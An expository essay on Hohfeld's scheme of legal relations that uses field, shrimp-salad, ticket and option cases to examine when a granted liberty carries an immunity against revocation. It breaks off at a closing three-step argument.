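# Hohfeldian Immunities and the Revocability of Granted Liberties

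## Hohfeld's eight legal relations

A Hohfeldian immunity is the legal position of a person whose rights, freedoms or obligations somebody else has no legal power to change. The term comes from Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American law professor at Stanford and later Yale, who distinguished immunities from several other things that lawyers call "rights", including liberties. A liberty is the absence of a duty not to do something. People often have a liberty without an immunity that protects it. A camper who has a farmer's permission is at liberty to pitch a tent tonight, but the farmer may still be able to end the permission in the morning. Subjects whose freedoms depend on a ruler's discretion are in much the same position, and most people might be too if a small group controlled the AI systems that did the work of a state.

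Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, attacked the assumption that every legal relation can be reduced to rights and duties. On Hohfeld's analysis, ordinary legal talk uses the word "right" for four different positions. A worker has a "right" to her wages, meaning that somebody owes her the money. A visitor has a "right" to walk on the beach, meaning that he has no duty to stay off it. A car's owner has a "right" to sell it, meaning that she can change who owns it. A professor may have a "right" not to lose her post, meaning that the university cannot end her appointment. Hohfeld warned that "chameleon-hued words are a peril both to clear thought and to lucid expression", because a judge who uses one word for all four positions can prove that a person has a right in one sense and then draw a conclusion that holds only in another.

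In the annotated edition *Wesley Hohfeld's Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (2021), Sichelman calls Hohfeld's article one of the most-cited in law and finds that it influenced the drafters of the first Restatement of Property and the United States Supreme Court. Hohfeld meant it for students, but both students and professors have had trouble following it. Many of his first students at Yale signed a petition asking the university's president to send him back to Stanford. He died at 39 with the project unfinished. In their *Introduction* to the essay collection *Wesley Hohfeld A Century Later* (2022), Balganesh, Sichelman and Smith credit Ernst Bierling and John Salmond with earlier versions of the scheme, and note that despite its fame it never became a standard part of legal teaching.

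### The eight positions

Hohfeld thought that formal definitions of such basic relations would be unsatisfactory or even useless. He preferred to show how the relations stand to one another and then work through cases. Later writers have defined them anyway, and the table below adapts the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005). It uses the modern names "claim" for what Hohfeld called a right in the strict sense, "liberty" for his "privilege", and "no-claim" for his "no-right".

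| If A has a... | this means that... | B has the correlative | A lacks the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim | B has a duty to A to do, or not to do, something | duty | no-claim |
| liberty | A has no duty to B not to do something | no-claim | duty |
| power | A can, under the rules, change B's legal relations | liability | disability |
| immunity | B cannot, under the rules, change A's legal relations | disability | liability |

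Correlatives describe a single relation from each party's side. If A has a claim against B, that alone means B has a duty to A. Opposites concern one person. With respect to the same matter, A has either a power or a disability, but never both.

Liberty is the opposite of duty only when the duty has contrary content, so a liberty to do something excludes a duty not to do it but is compatible with a duty to do it. Hohfeld imagines a landowner, X, who has contracted with Y to go onto X's own land. X then has both a duty and a liberty to enter, but no duty to stay off. Freedom in the everyday sense usually takes two liberties, one to act and one to refrain. Wenar (2005), in *The Nature of Rights*, gives the example of a chess player who may capture a pawn *en passant* or leave it on the board. A sheriff chasing a suspect has a liberty to break down a locked door, but if his orders are to break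 it down, he may have no liberty to leave it standing.

### An owner and a walker

Suppose a woman owns a field and a man wants to walk across it. At first he has a duty to stay off. When she tells him he may cross, that duty ends. In this story, every legal statement about one of them has a counterpart about the other.

| About the owner | The same relation, stated about the walker |
|---|---|
| She has a claim that he stay off. | He has a duty to her to stay off. |
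| She has a no-claim concerning his crossing. | He has a liberty, as against her, to cross. |
| She has a power to end his duty. | He has a liability: she can end his duty. |
| She has an immunity against his selling the field. | He has a disability: he cannot sell her field. |
| She has a disability: she cannot restore his duty. | He has an immunity against the return of his duty. |

The owner has the claim before she speaks and the no-claim afterward. The pair at the bottom of the table, immunity and disability, may never apply in this story. It applies only if the owner has lost the power to restore the walker's duty. Nothing in the definition of a liberty removes that power, since the walker may cross today whether or not the owner could forbid it tomorrow.

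The no-claim is the one position of the eight that scholars still argue over. In the other pairs, both positions have the same content. If she has a claim that he stay off, he has a duty to stay off. Hohfeld broke this pattern when he wrote that the correlative of a liberty to enter is a "no-right" that the person shall *not* enter. Mark McBride's *Keeping Hohfeld Simple* (2024) restores the pattern by making the no-claim concern what the other person is at liberty to do. Michael Green supports this change in his review for the online journal Jotwell. The table above follows McBride.

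Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore go further and argue, as Green reports it, that a liberty is only the absence of a duty, and that an absence has no correlative. The English jurist Frederick Pollock had made a similar objection, and Hohfeld replied that a rule permitting an act is just as real as a rule forbidding it. Green answers with the example of two New Yorkers who make a contract for work on land in New York. Uzbek law gives the workman no duty to go onto the land, but it would be odd to say that it gives him a liberty to stay away, since Uzbekistan does not regulate the matter at all. This looks like a good argument that a legal liberty can be more than a gap in the rules. The distinction makes little difference where one legal system plainly governs both people, as in the example of the field, and "no duty not to" will serve as a definition there. On either view, a liberty does not include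 any guarantee that it will continue.

### A liberty without a claim

The walker's liberty to cross the field does not by itself oblige the owner to let him cross. Hohfeld's best-known example shows why. The jurist John Chipman Gray had written that eating shrimp salad was an interest of his, that the law would protect this interest if he could pay for the salad, and that he therefore had a right to eat shrimp salad he had paid for. Hohfeld found two sets of relations inside that "right". Gray has liberties, as against everyone else, to eat the salad, and he also has claims that they not interfere while he eats.

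To separate the two sets, Hohfeld changes who owns the food. Now A, B, C and D own the salad, and X has a duty to each of them to leave it alone. They then tell him that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not agree to stay out of his way. This licence ends his duties, so he violates nobody's rights if he eats the salad. If A grips the dish so firmly that X cannot reach the salad, A does not violate any right of X's either, because A never took on a duty to let go. X still has a liberty to eat the salad, even though A is stopping him.

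Hohfeld then reverses the example, so that X owns the salad and contracts with Y never to eat it. X gives up his liberty to eat it as against Y but keeps that liberty as against A, B, C and D, to whom he promised nothing. He also keeps his claim that Y not eat the salad. So a person can have a liberty to use a thing without a claim that others let him use it, and can have a claim that another person leave a thing alone without a liberty, as against that person, to use it himself. Any duty not to interfere with a liberty must come from some further agreement or rule.

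Hohfeld believed that eminent judges had confused liberties with rights. In *Quinn v. Leathem*, decided by the House of Lords in 1901, Lord Lindley began with a person's liberty to earn a living and to deal with anyone willing to deal with him. He then called this liberty a right and wrote that "its correlative is the general duty of every one not to prevent" its free exercise. Hohfeld called this step a non sequitur, because the liberty implies only that other people have a no-claim. Whether they should also have a duty not to interfere is a question of justice and policy, which a court ought to argue on the merits.

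Balganesh and colleagues allow that Hohfeld perhaps relied too heavily on judges' wording when he accused them of errors in thinking, and a judge may reach a sound result in loose language. In this passage, though, the wording supports Hohfeld. Lindley presented the duty as coming with the liberty, when he needed a separate reason for it. People still make the same inference outside the courts. Wenar imagines a controversial author who says that a bookshop violated his right to free expression by refusing to stock his book. The author does have a liberty to publish, but he is asserting a different thing against the bookshop, a claim that others help to spread his work, which is much harder to defend.

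### Powers, and freedom from powers

Claims, duties, liberties and no-claims fix what people may and must do at a given time. The other four relations concern how legal relations change. Hohfeld observes that a change can result from events nobody controls or from facts under somebody's control. In the second case, the person whose control is paramount has the power to make the change. For example, an owner has the power to sell her car or to abandon it. Hohfeld distinguishes this legal power from the physical or mental ability to do something.

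A person has a liability when someone else has the power to make such a change to his legal position. The term does not imply fault or debt. Hohfeld's example is a Virginia statute under which free white men aged twenty-one to sixty were "liable to serve as jurors". Each man had a liability to acquire a duty to serve, which would arise only when the litigants and the officers of the court took the necessary steps. A liability can be welcome. When the owner of a watch has the power to abandon it, everyone else has a liability to receive, without being asked, a liberty to pick the watch up and a power to become its owner. The walker's liability to have his duty lifted is also welcome.

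Having a power is also different from being at liberty to use it. A landowner who has contracted with Y not to sell to Z still has the power to sell to Z. Selling would breach her duty to Y, but Hohfeld's analysis gives no reason to think that the duty cancels the power. A promise not to exercise a power therefore does less than removing the power would.

Hohfeld explains that a power stands to an immunity as a claim stands to a liberty. A claim is something a person holds affirmatively against another, and a liberty is freedom from another's claim. Likewise, a power is affirmative "control" over a legal relation, and an immunity is "freedom from the legal power or 'control' of another as regards some legal relation". If the walker has a liberty to cross, the owner has no ground for complaint when he does, and if he also has an immunity, she cannot change their legal relation to give herself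 one.

The distinction has had financial consequences. For over a century, American companies had litigated over tax exemptions, which on Hohfeld's analysis are immunities from the state's power to tax. In an 1895 case, one insurance company's charter granted it "all the rights, privileges, and immunities" of an older company, and the next charter in the series omitted the word "immunities". Justice Peckham, writing for the Supreme Court, thought the omission was significant because "immunity" expresses a tax exemption more clearly than "right" or "privilege".

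Immunities are not always worth having. In an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a city council has no power to award a resident a pension, so the resident has an immunity against receiving one. Nobody would call this immunity a right. An immunity is valuable when the change it rules out would be bad for its holder.

### The licence and the liberty

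The owner's words in the field and the announcement about the salad were both licences. Lawyers often speak as though the licence were the freedom that the walker or the diner then has, and even Wenar lists "license" as another name for a liberty. Hohfeld thought this confused facts with their legal effect. He called facts "operative" if, under the general rules in force, they suffice to change legal relations. For him, a licence is the group of operative facts that creates a particular liberty. In the field, the licence is the owner's act of telling the walker that he may cross, in circumstances where the law gives her words that effect, and the liberty is what the walker has as a result.

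A legal relation can outlast the act that created it. Hohfeld makes this point about offers to sell, which lawyers describe as "remaining open". The events that make up the offer are over by the time the other party receives it, but that party's power to accept, which is a legal relation, remains open. A licence works the same way. The owner's act of permission is over once she has finished speaking, but the walker's liberty lasts until some new fact ends it. How secure he is depends on which later facts could end his liberty and who controls them. Her words may bear on this, if she said "until Sunday" or "for as long as I own the field", but the mere fact that she gave permission does not settle it.

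### Orders of relations

Legal relations form levels because powers and immunities concern other legal relations. Wenar calls liberties and claims first-order because they concern what people do with their bodies, their fields and other things. Second-order powers and immunities concern changes to first-order relations. A third-order power lets its holder change who holds second-order powers, and a third-order immunity protects its holder's second-order relations against change. The series can continue upward. Wenar suggests that a political constitution is a structure of such layered relations.

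In a naval example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck exercises a second-order power, because her order gives him a new duty. An admiral who relieves the captain of her command exercises a third-order power, because he takes away her power to give such orders. In the field example, the walker's liberty to cross is a first-order relation and the owner's power to grant it is second-order. A legislature that could strip the owner of that power would hold a third-order power.

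Wenar's example of a second-order immunity is academic tenure. Every professor has a right to teach and do research at her university. A tenured professor also has a right that the university not annul that right, because the university lacks the power to fire her. An untenured colleague who gives the same lectures has the same first-order liberties, so watching what each of them may do would not show which one has tenure. They differ in whether the university has the power to annul those liberties.

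Actual tenure usually covers less than Wenar's short description suggests, since universities commonly keep a power to dismiss for serious misconduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a narrower immunity, against dismissal for publishing unpopular views. An immunity can thus protect a position against change on some grounds but not others.

If a legislature can rewrite the university's governing rules, it can give the university the power it now lacks to dismiss a tenured professor. The professor's immunity against her employer would not prevent this. She would need a third-order immunity against the legislature. The encyclopedia cites the Takings Clause of the United States Constitution as a qualified immunity of this order, because under it the government cannot simply annul a landowner's right to sell a parcel of her land.

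### Immune against whom

The professor can be immune against the university and liable to the legislature because each of Hohfeld's relations holds between two parties. Lawyers speak of property as a right against the whole world. As Balganesh and colleagues explain, Hohfeld broke such a right up into many similar relations, each between the owner and one other person, and called them "multital". The sentence "she has an immunity" is therefore incomplete without the party who lacks the power and the legal relation that party cannot change.

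In Hohfeld's example, a landowner has an immunity against her neighbour because he has no power to transfer her land to himself or anyone else. She has the same immunity against nearly everybody. If a court then issues a writ of execution, an order that empowers a sheriff to sell her property, she has a liability to the sheriff but keeps her immunity against the neighbour. If the law exempts some of her parcels from forced sale, she has an immunity against the sheriff for those parcels and a liability to him for the rest. She can also create a liability herself by appointing an agent to sell one of the parcels, which gives the agent a power over that parcel and ends her immunity against the agent with respect to it.

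## What a granted liberty protects and what it leaves open to revocation

A man who has permission to cross a field can lose the benefit of it in two ways. The owner can get in his way while he still has permission, or she can take the permission back. He has *security in exercise* if nobody may stop him while his liberty lasts, and *security of tenure* if nobody can end it. In Hohfeld's scheme, he needs a claim for security in exercise and an immunity for security of tenure.

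Someone permitted to enter a field can have a claim against interference or an immunity from revocation without having the other. The owner might promise to leave her gate open for as long as he has permission, but keep the power to withdraw that permission. Or she might give up that power and promise nothing about the gate. He would then never again be a trespasser in her field, but he might find the gate locked every morning. Hohfeld's diner is in a similar position because he has permission to eat the salad, but somebody could hold on to it.

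Judges noticed the gap between permission and protection long before Hohfeld. The Court of Exchequer's *Wood v Leadbitter* (1845) recounts a case of 1619 in which a man had permission to keep his hay on a field until he could conveniently sell it. The landowner let the field to a tenant, whose cattle ate the hay. Justice Dodderidge thought that the tenant could put cattle in his own field and had no duty to stop them eating the hay. In his view, the owner of the hay had been foolish not to get a covenant allowing him to fence the stack. On this view, the man had a liberty to leave his hay in the field but no claim that the tenant keep cattle off the hay. The chief justice was less sure, and the court decided the case on the ground that two years had been more than enough time to sell the hay.

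### Four packages

Suppose the owner can offer the walker any of four packages. In the table, we assume that no other rule of law helps the walker and that locking the gate does not count as revoking his permission.

| What the walker has | If she locks the gate | If she says "I revoke" | His remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bare liberty:** he has no duty to stay off. | She does him no wrong. He keeps his liberty but cannot get in. | His liberty ends, and she does him no wrong. | None. |
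| **Protected liberty:** he also has a claim that she not obstruct him while the liberty lasts. | She breaches her duty. He keeps his liberty. | His liberty ends, and so does his claim to an open gate. She does him no wrong. | Damages, or an order to open the gate, for obstruction before she revoked. Nothing for the revocation. |
| **Promised liberty:** she also has a duty not to revoke. | She breaches her duty. He keeps his liberty. | His liberty ends, and she breaches her duty by ending it. He must leave. | Damages for the obstruction and for the revocation. If he refuses to leave, she may remove him. |
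| **Irrevocable liberty:** he has the claim against obstruction, and she has no power to revoke. | She breaches her duty. He keeps his liberty. | Nothing changes. He may go on crossing. | Damages or an order for the obstruction, and damages for assault if she has him removed. |

A protected liberty gives the walker limited protection if the owner can revoke it. She can lock the walker out without breaching any duty, provided she revokes the liberty first.

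If a landowner promises not to revoke a walker's liberty to be on her land, revoking it is a breach of duty. The promise is enough to stop an owner who keeps her word, but she still has the power to end the liberty. If she breaks her promise, the walker can complain about the breach, but he will be trespassing if he stays. If the liberty is irrevocable, she has no power to end it, so she doesn't need a duty not to revoke it.

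In *Wood v Leadbitter*, the Court of Exchequer discussed two earlier cases about locked gates. In *Wood v Lake*, a landowner agreed to let a man stack coal on his land for seven years, then locked the gate after three. The coal's owner sued and won. The court doubted that the permission could have given him a lasting right over the land, and thought he might have won because the landowner had broken a contract. On that reading, he had a promised liberty. In *Wood v Manley*, a man bought hay lying on someone else's land. The conditions of sale, to which the occupier agreed, allowed him to fetch it at any time until Lady Day, 25 March. The occupier locked the gate before then, the buyer broke it open, and the occupier sued him for trespass. The trial judge told the jury that the permission was irrevocable, and the buyer won. He had an irrevocable liberty, which covered breaking the gate.

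Actual law can protect a bare liberty slightly more than the table indicates. In the House of Lords case *Winter Garden Theatre v Millennium Productions* (1948), Viscount Simon considered a man who has free permission to walk across a field. The owner can revoke the permission by giving notice, but if the man is halfway across, he does not become a trespasser until he has had a chance to get off the land. For those few minutes he has a small immunity, because nothing the owner says can make his presence wrongful. The revocation also does not turn his earlier crossings into trespasses.

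### Why a revocable liberty can feel secure

Many people with a bare liberty would never notice that they lack a matching claim. H. L. A. Hart explained why in an essay on legal rights in *Essays on Bentham* (1982). According to Deigh's *Rights and the Authority of Law*, Hart used the essay to defend his own account of rights against Jeremy Bentham's. One of Hart's examples is a man's liberty to scratch his head. Nobody has a specific duty to let him, but it is hard to stop him without taking hold of him, which everyone has a general duty not to do.

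Hart called these general duties a "protective perimeter" around the liberty. They include the duties not to assault people, lock them up or damage their property, whatever those people are doing. They do not rule out every kind of interference. In another of Hart's examples, a man looks over his garden fence at his neighbour. She may not climb over and hit him, but she may put up a screen, which blocks his view without breaching any duty to him.

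These gaps can do serious harm. Singer (1983), in *The Legal Rights Debate in Analytical Jurisprudence from Bentham to Hohfeld*, says earlier theorists tried to reconcile freedom of action with security from harm by treating liberty as a matter of acts that affect nobody else, so that one person's liberty never threatens another's security. Singer thinks the greatest fault of this view was that it failed to account for damage for which the law gives no redress. He quotes an example from Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, in which someone in a position of authority advises people not to employ a certain doctor. It is desirable for people to be free to advise each other, but undesirable for the doctor to lose his business. Holmes concluded that the law has to draw a line somewhere between the two.

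Even if the walker has only a bare liberty to cross the field, the owner may not trip him or beat him with a stick. She may lock her gate, however, and this is the main gap in his protection. If there is no gate, or she has never thought of locking it, he might cross for years without interference and could easily conclude that he has a right to cross.

His experience so far is evidence only about security in exercise. General duties such as the duty not to assault do not stop the owner from revoking his permission, and some of the protection they give him depends on his still having it. If she grabs him by the arm and marches him off the field while he has permission, she assaults him. If she first revokes the permission, which she can do in two words, and he stays after she has given him time to leave, she can lawfully remove him in the same way, because the duty not to assault has an exception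 for reasonable force against trespassers.

### The ticket cases

Three cases about people thrown out of public entertainments show how much depends on whether the owner has a duty not to revoke permission to stay or has no power to revoke it. In each case, a paying customer sued for assault, and the defence was that he had become a trespasser.

In 1843 Wood bought a one-guinea ticket to the grandstand enclosure at the Doncaster races, good for all four days. Lord Eglintoun, the steward of the races, ordered him out for something he had allegedly done at an earlier meeting. When Wood refused to go, Leadbitter, a police officer acting on Eglintoun's orders, took him by the arm and put him out without unnecessary violence. Nobody returned his guinea. The Court of Exchequer ruled against Wood, even though it assumed that he had behaved properly and that his ticket had entitled him to be there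 until he was told to go.

Baron Alderson, who gave the judgment, relied on a distinction that Chief Justice Vaughan had drawn in the seventeenth century. Permission to hunt in a man's park is a mere licence, which makes the hunting lawful but transfers nothing. Permission to hunt and carry away the deer also includes a grant of the deer. The owner can revoke a mere licence, but he generally cannot revoke a licence that goes with a grant, because he would be defeating his own grant. Alderson thought Wood was claiming something like a right of way, which a landowner could create only by deed. Wood had no deed, so he had a mere licence, even though he had paid for it. Alderson left open whether Wood could sue for breach of contract, but even a good contract claim would not have given him a right to stay "in spite of the owner of the soil".

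In *Hurst v Picture Theatres* (1915), Mr Hurst paid sixpence to see a film at a cinema and sat down. Several employees, including the manager, asked him to come outside, but he refused. After a policeman declined to eject him, a porter lifted him out of his seat, and Hurst then walked out quietly. The cinema argued that he had not paid and that, even if he had, *Wood v Leadbitter* allowed it to eject him. The jury found that he had paid, and the Court of Appeal upheld his damages for assault by two to one.

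Lord Justice Buckley pointed out that, if the cinema was right, a theatre could turn a man out in the middle of a performance, sell his seat to somebody else, and then do the same to the buyer. He gave two main reasons why the cinema was wrong. First, Hurst had a licence coupled with a grant. The cinema had granted him a right to see the film, and he needed the licence to enter to exercise that right. Second, the cinema had contracted, for money, not to revoke the licence before the film ended. English courts by then applied both the common law and equity, a body of rules under which judges could order people to keep certain promises, and Buckley thought they should enforce this one.

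The argument about a grant is bad because it counts the same permission twice, once as a licence to sit in the cinema and again as a grant of whatever Hurst wanted to do there. By the same reasoning, the walker's licence to enter the field would be coupled with a grant of a right to cross it, and hardly any licence would be revocable. The argument from the promise is better, and the High Court of Australia tested it directly in *Cowell v The Rosehill Racecourse Company Limited* (1937).

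Albert Cowell claimed £5,000 for assault. He said that he had paid four shillings to watch the races at Rosehill, and that the company had promised not to revoke his permission before the races finished but then revoked it and had him removed by force. The company demurred, arguing that Cowell's reply failed in law even if its facts were true. The judges therefore assumed that the company had made and broken the promise, and only had to decide whether Cowell was a trespasser when the company's men removed him.

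Four of the five judges decided that he had. Chief Justice Latham observed that nobody in *Wood v Leadbitter* had suggested that a contract could prevent a licence from being "effectually (though possibly wrongfully)" revoked. Justice Dixon said that an owner who revokes in breach of contract has to pay damages, but the customer can no longer rely on the licence and has to leave. In his view, a contract of this kind puts obligations on the owner without changing her rights over the land. This is the promised liberty from the table, because the company had a duty not to revoke the licence but still had the power to revoke it.

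Latham also worried about where *Hurst* would lead. An employer who wrongfully dismisses a worker must pay damages but need not let him keep working on the premises, and the same is true of a landowner who ejects a builder mid-job. If a promise not to revoke made a cinema ticket irrevocable, Latham could not see why the worker and the builder should have to leave. He added that if every ticket-holder in an overcrowded hall had an irrevocable permission, the manager could not clear people out for the audience's safety without risking a string of actions for assault. A court could read exceptions into the contract, but someone would have to decide why A should leave rather than B.

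Justice Evatt dissented. He conceded that Buckley had gone too far in treating a right to watch a film as a kind of property. But the company had taken Cowell's money in return for a promise not to use its power to revoke, and Evatt thought a court of equity should hold it to that promise. If Cowell could have reached a judge in time, the judge should have ordered the company to let him stay. It would be odd if the company could improve its legal position by throwing him out first. Evatt did not think bad behaviour posed much difficulty, since an order not to revoke *in breach of the contract* would still let the company remove a customer who broke his side of it.

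Dixon and Evatt, who reached opposite conclusions, disagreed about whether Cowell had an equitable right. Both accepted that he could have used such a right in his action for assault, so the fact that New South Wales still administered common law and equity separately does not explain the result.

The majority seems right on the conceptual point that a promise not to revoke does not in itself remove the power to revoke, even if the customer paid for it. But Evatt did not need to deny this, because a legal system can have a rule that a paid promise not to revoke makes revocation ineffective, and after *Hurst* England had something close to one. Evatt would have left the company's common-law power in place but stopped the company from relying on it against Cowell. For Cowell this would have been as good as an immunity. In *Winter Garden*, Viscount Simon approved of *Hurst* and thought that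 nobody should still treat *Wood v Leadbitter* as an authority. So in the mid-twentieth century a well-behaved customer in London could stay when the manager told him to leave, while a customer in Sydney with the same promise had to leave and sue.

### What the courts were looking for

The judges in *Cowell* mostly asked whether the ticket gave its holder a property right or only a contractual one. Dixon quoted Holmes's opinion for the United States Supreme Court in a similar 1913 case. Holmes reasoned that a contract binds the person who makes it but does not create an interest in the land. A racegoer without a right enforceable against the landowner *and third persons* could sue for breach but could not insist on staying. Latham found the property view absurd, writing that fifty thousand people who pay to watch a football match do not acquire fifty thousand interests in the football ground.

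In "Faulty Analysis in Easement and License Cases" (1917), Hohfeld complained that judges used words such as "easement", "licence" and "right" for mixtures of legal relations that they should have separated. He had laid the groundwork in 1913, when he wrote that lawyers use "property" sometimes for a physical object and sometimes for the legal relations that concern it, and often slide from one to the other. They also contrast full ownership of land, as something solid, with an "incorporeal" right such as a right of way, although all legal interests are intangible. The landowner and the holder of the right of way both have collections of legal relations, and the owner's collection is much larger.

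This view of property makes the ticket cases easier to follow. An easement over a field includes a liberty to cross, claims against obstruction and an immunity against the owner's ending the arrangement at will. A mere licence includes the liberty and may include little else. In principle, any number of combinations could fall between the two. A spectator could have an immunity against the racecourse company alone, until the end of the last race, without a right against the rest of the world or a later buyer of the land. Fifty thousand spectators could each have such an immunity without anyone having to regard them as part-owners of the ground. Holmes therefore asked for too much when he looked for a right against third persons, since Cowell needed only an immunity against the company for an afternoon.

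Hohfeld's analysis shows that the majority still had a choice to make after deciding that Cowell had no property in the racecourse, though it does not show that he should have won. Latham's overcrowded hall is a reason against giving every spectator an absolute immunity, but a weaker reason against a qualified one, which would leave the company with a power to revoke for misbehaviour, bad weather or an emergency. Dixon himself thought such conditions were implicit in the contract. The difficulty with a qualified immunity is that somebody has to decide on the spot whether there really is an emergency. Under the majority's rule, the spectator has to leave either way, and a court can decide later whether the company owes him anything.

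### When damages are enough

A lawyer might object that this overstates the difference. If the owner must pay for a wrongful revocation, the walker gets either his crossing or its value in money, and most commercial promises are protected no better. Latham made the similar point that courts normally award damages to a disappointed buyer of goods or a wrongfully dismissed employee rather than force the other party to perform.

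In some cases, the holder of a liberty seems to have little need for an immunity against revocation if he is owed a duty backed by full compensation. Suppose a landowner has given a walker permission to cross her field. Crossing it for the rest of the summer is worth £50 to him, and keeping him out is worth £80 to her because she has found a tenant for the land. If he had an immunity, she would be unable to revoke the permission without his agreement, and he might hold out for most of the £80. If she instead has a duty not to revoke, and a court will certainly make her pay him £50 for breaching it, she will revoke and pay, and he will be no worse off than if he had kept crossing the field.

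However, the walker's protection depends on the size of the award and his chance of receiving it. If the court awards only the £4 he paid for his permission, the owner has a reason to revoke whenever she would gain more than £4, and he bears the other £46 of his loss. If the award would be £50 but he has only an even chance of getting it, she expects to pay £25. More generally, if she cares only about money, she will revoke when her gain is greater than the likely award multiplied by the chance that she has to pay it. So the walker is fully protected only if the award covers his whole loss and he is sure to receive it.

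In the ticket cases the award could fall well short. Cowell claimed £5,000 for the assault, 25,000 times what he had paid to get in, though he might never have been awarded anything like that sum. But Dixon thought that damages for breach of contract would not include anything for the assault, because Cowell had a duty to leave and the company could lawfully remove him when he refused. Dixon left open whether a customer could ever recover more than the price of admission. He added that people who disliked the rule should blame the way courts measured damages in contract more than the rule itself. This reply is fair but only partial, since more generous damages would narrow the gap between a duty not to revoke and a disability.

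Damages are an inadequate remedy for a revoked licence when the person has lost something that money does not replace. Dixon's leading American authority was *Burton v Scherpf*, a Massachusetts case of 1861. A black man bought a ticket to a public concert, took his place and was thrown out because of his colour. He sued for assault. The court held that he had a mere licence, that the defendant had revoked it, and that he might have a claim for breach of contract. A refund of the ticket price would have done very little to redress his exclusion. Latham suggested that a person in this position could avoid the indignity by "recognizing the law and going quietly", but Burton would still have had to leave a concert because he was black.

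The walker's claim to compensation protects him only if the owner cannot cancel it along with his permission to cross. In an ordinary dispute over a field she cannot, because she does not control the courts and cannot repeal the law of contract. He therefore has an immunity that protects his claim to damages, although she can still revoke his liberty to cross. A grantor who could cancel both could revoke the liberty without paying compensation.

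## Grants that do confer immunity, and the condition they depend on

Unlike the grantors in the ticket cases, someone who sells property loses the power to take back the liberties that come with it. If the owner of the field sells it to the walker, she cannot take it back a week later because she has found a better buyer. Even if she says "I revoke the sale", he still owns the field. He may cross it whenever he wants, and she now needs his permission to do the same. Someone who sells an option, which entitles the buyer to purchase something at a fixed price within a fixed time, cannot withdraw it early either.

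### What the buyer of a field gets

The buyer has claims that other people stay off the field. He also has an immunity, because other people cannot end those claims, or the rest of his position as owner, just by saying so. The Oxford lawyer A. M. Honoré paired these protections in the title of a 1960 article, "Rights of Exclusion and Immunities Against Divesting" (divesting someone of property means taking away his title to it). Dickey's *A Fresh Approach to the Analysis of Legal Relations* lists the article among the comments on and criticisms of Hohfeld's scheme.

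In 1961 Honoré listed eleven standard incidents of ownership, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* summarises. One is a "right to security", an immunity against expropriation. Another is that ownership has no fixed end date. But Honoré also included "liability to execution", under which an owner who fails to pay his debts can lose what he owns, like the landowner who faces the sheriff in Hohfeld's example.

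The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an owner's immunity with the fact that other people "cannot simply dissolve their duties not to trespass". If they could, his claim to keep them out would end whenever someone wanted to come in. Some theorists treat immunity as the hallmark of property. This seems too strong, because a tenured professor has an immunity but cannot sell her post or leave it to her children. A more common view is that owners need some control over who enters their property, how they themselves use it, and whether to sell it. A courtier might have all of this control over an estate that the king could take back at any time, though that risk would make the estate hard to sell.

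Even a sale can leave the seller able to recover the land. Hohfeld discusses an owner who transfers land on a condition, for example that nobody opens a pub on it. If somebody does, the original owner has a liberty to enter the land and a power to end the new owner's title by entering. The new owner keeps the title until the original owner enters.

### Whiteacre

Hohfeld's best example of an irrevocable grant concerns a power rather than a liberty, but the question of whether the grantor can take it back is the same. A mails B an offer to sell him a piece of land, Whiteacre, for $10,000. Once B receives it, he can bind them both to a sale by posting an acceptance. Hohfeld supposes that the land is worth $15,000 and concludes that B's power, together with A's matching liability, seems to be worth about $5,000 to B.

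That figure assumes B gets to use his power. If A has made an ordinary offer, he can revoke it at any time before B accepts. If B needs a month to raise the money, and there is a 40 per cent chance that A will revoke before then, B's expected gain is only $3,000. It would not help B if A had written that the offer was open until the end of the month. In a 1912 case that Hohfeld cites, the Supreme Court of California explained that someone who gives an option for nothing may revoke it before the other party accepts, even if the stated time has not run out. If B has paid for the option, A cannot withdraw it during that time.

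B's payment therefore gives him an immunity against A's ending his power. This immunity is most valuable when A most wants to revoke the option. If the price of Whiteacre rises to $20,000 during the month, the option is worth $10,000 to B, and A would save that much by cancelling it. If the price falls to $8,000, B will let the option lapse and A will have no reason to revoke it.

Christopher Columbus Langdell, the dean of Harvard Law School, thought that an irrevocable offer was legally impossible. In an 1880 summary of contract law, which Hohfeld quotes, Langdell accepted that A could make a binding promise to keep an offer open, but denied that this took away A's power to revoke it. He argued that both parties must will a contract at the moment they make it, so they cannot make one if A has changed his mind by the time B accepts. He also argued that if A could not revoke, his promise to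 keep the offer open would be a contract that nobody could break, which Langdell thought was impossible. On this view, A can revoke the offer and B can then claim damages, so an option is like the promised liberty to cross the field.

Hohfeld replied that Langdell had confused the offer with its legal effect. B's power to accept outlasts the offer that created it, and a legal rule can leave A unable to extinguish this power once B has paid for it. Hohfeld added that courts seemed to reach this result without difficulty, although they still explained it in terms of withdrawing offers.

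Langdell's argument about the parties' wills, which this reply does not directly address, is circular. A consented to a sale on these terms when he sold the option, and the law can treat that consent as enough. Courts already do something similar with ordinary offers. If A posts a revocation on Monday and B posts an acceptance on Tuesday, before A's letter has arrived, courts generally hold A to the contract even though he no longer wants it.

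Langdell was right that A cannot break a promise not to revoke an offer if revoking it has no effect. But this does not show that irrevocable offers are impossible, because the woman who sold her field cannot break the sale by revoking it either, and sales are possible. A can still wrong B by refusing to hand over the land after B accepts.

### A deathbed gift and a deed in escrow

In *Emery v. Clough*, a New Hampshire case of 1885 that Hohfeld quotes, Justice Smith explained that when a person who expects to die soon makes a gift of this kind, the recipient gets title on delivery, but the donor can revoke the gift until he dies. Suppose a dying man gives his nephew a watch. The nephew owns it immediately, but has to return it if his uncle changes his mind. When the uncle dies, the nephew becomes immune from revocation, although the uncle's creditors may still be able to take the watch.

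The buyer of a house can have an immunity before he has title, unlike the nephew, who has title but no immunity. In an escrow, the seller signs a deed and leaves it with a third person, who will hand it over once the buyer has paid. The seller still owns the house in the meantime, but on Hohfeld's analysis the buyer has an irrevocable power to become its owner by paying. Whether a grantor can undo a grant therefore depends on more than who owns the thing.

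### The condition for a lasting immunity

The reason why some grants confer immunity and others do not can be put as an argument:

1. A grantee is immune against the grantor only if the grantor lacks the power to end his liberty.
2. A grant removes that power only if some rule gives it that effect.
3. A grantor who can change the rule can regain the power.
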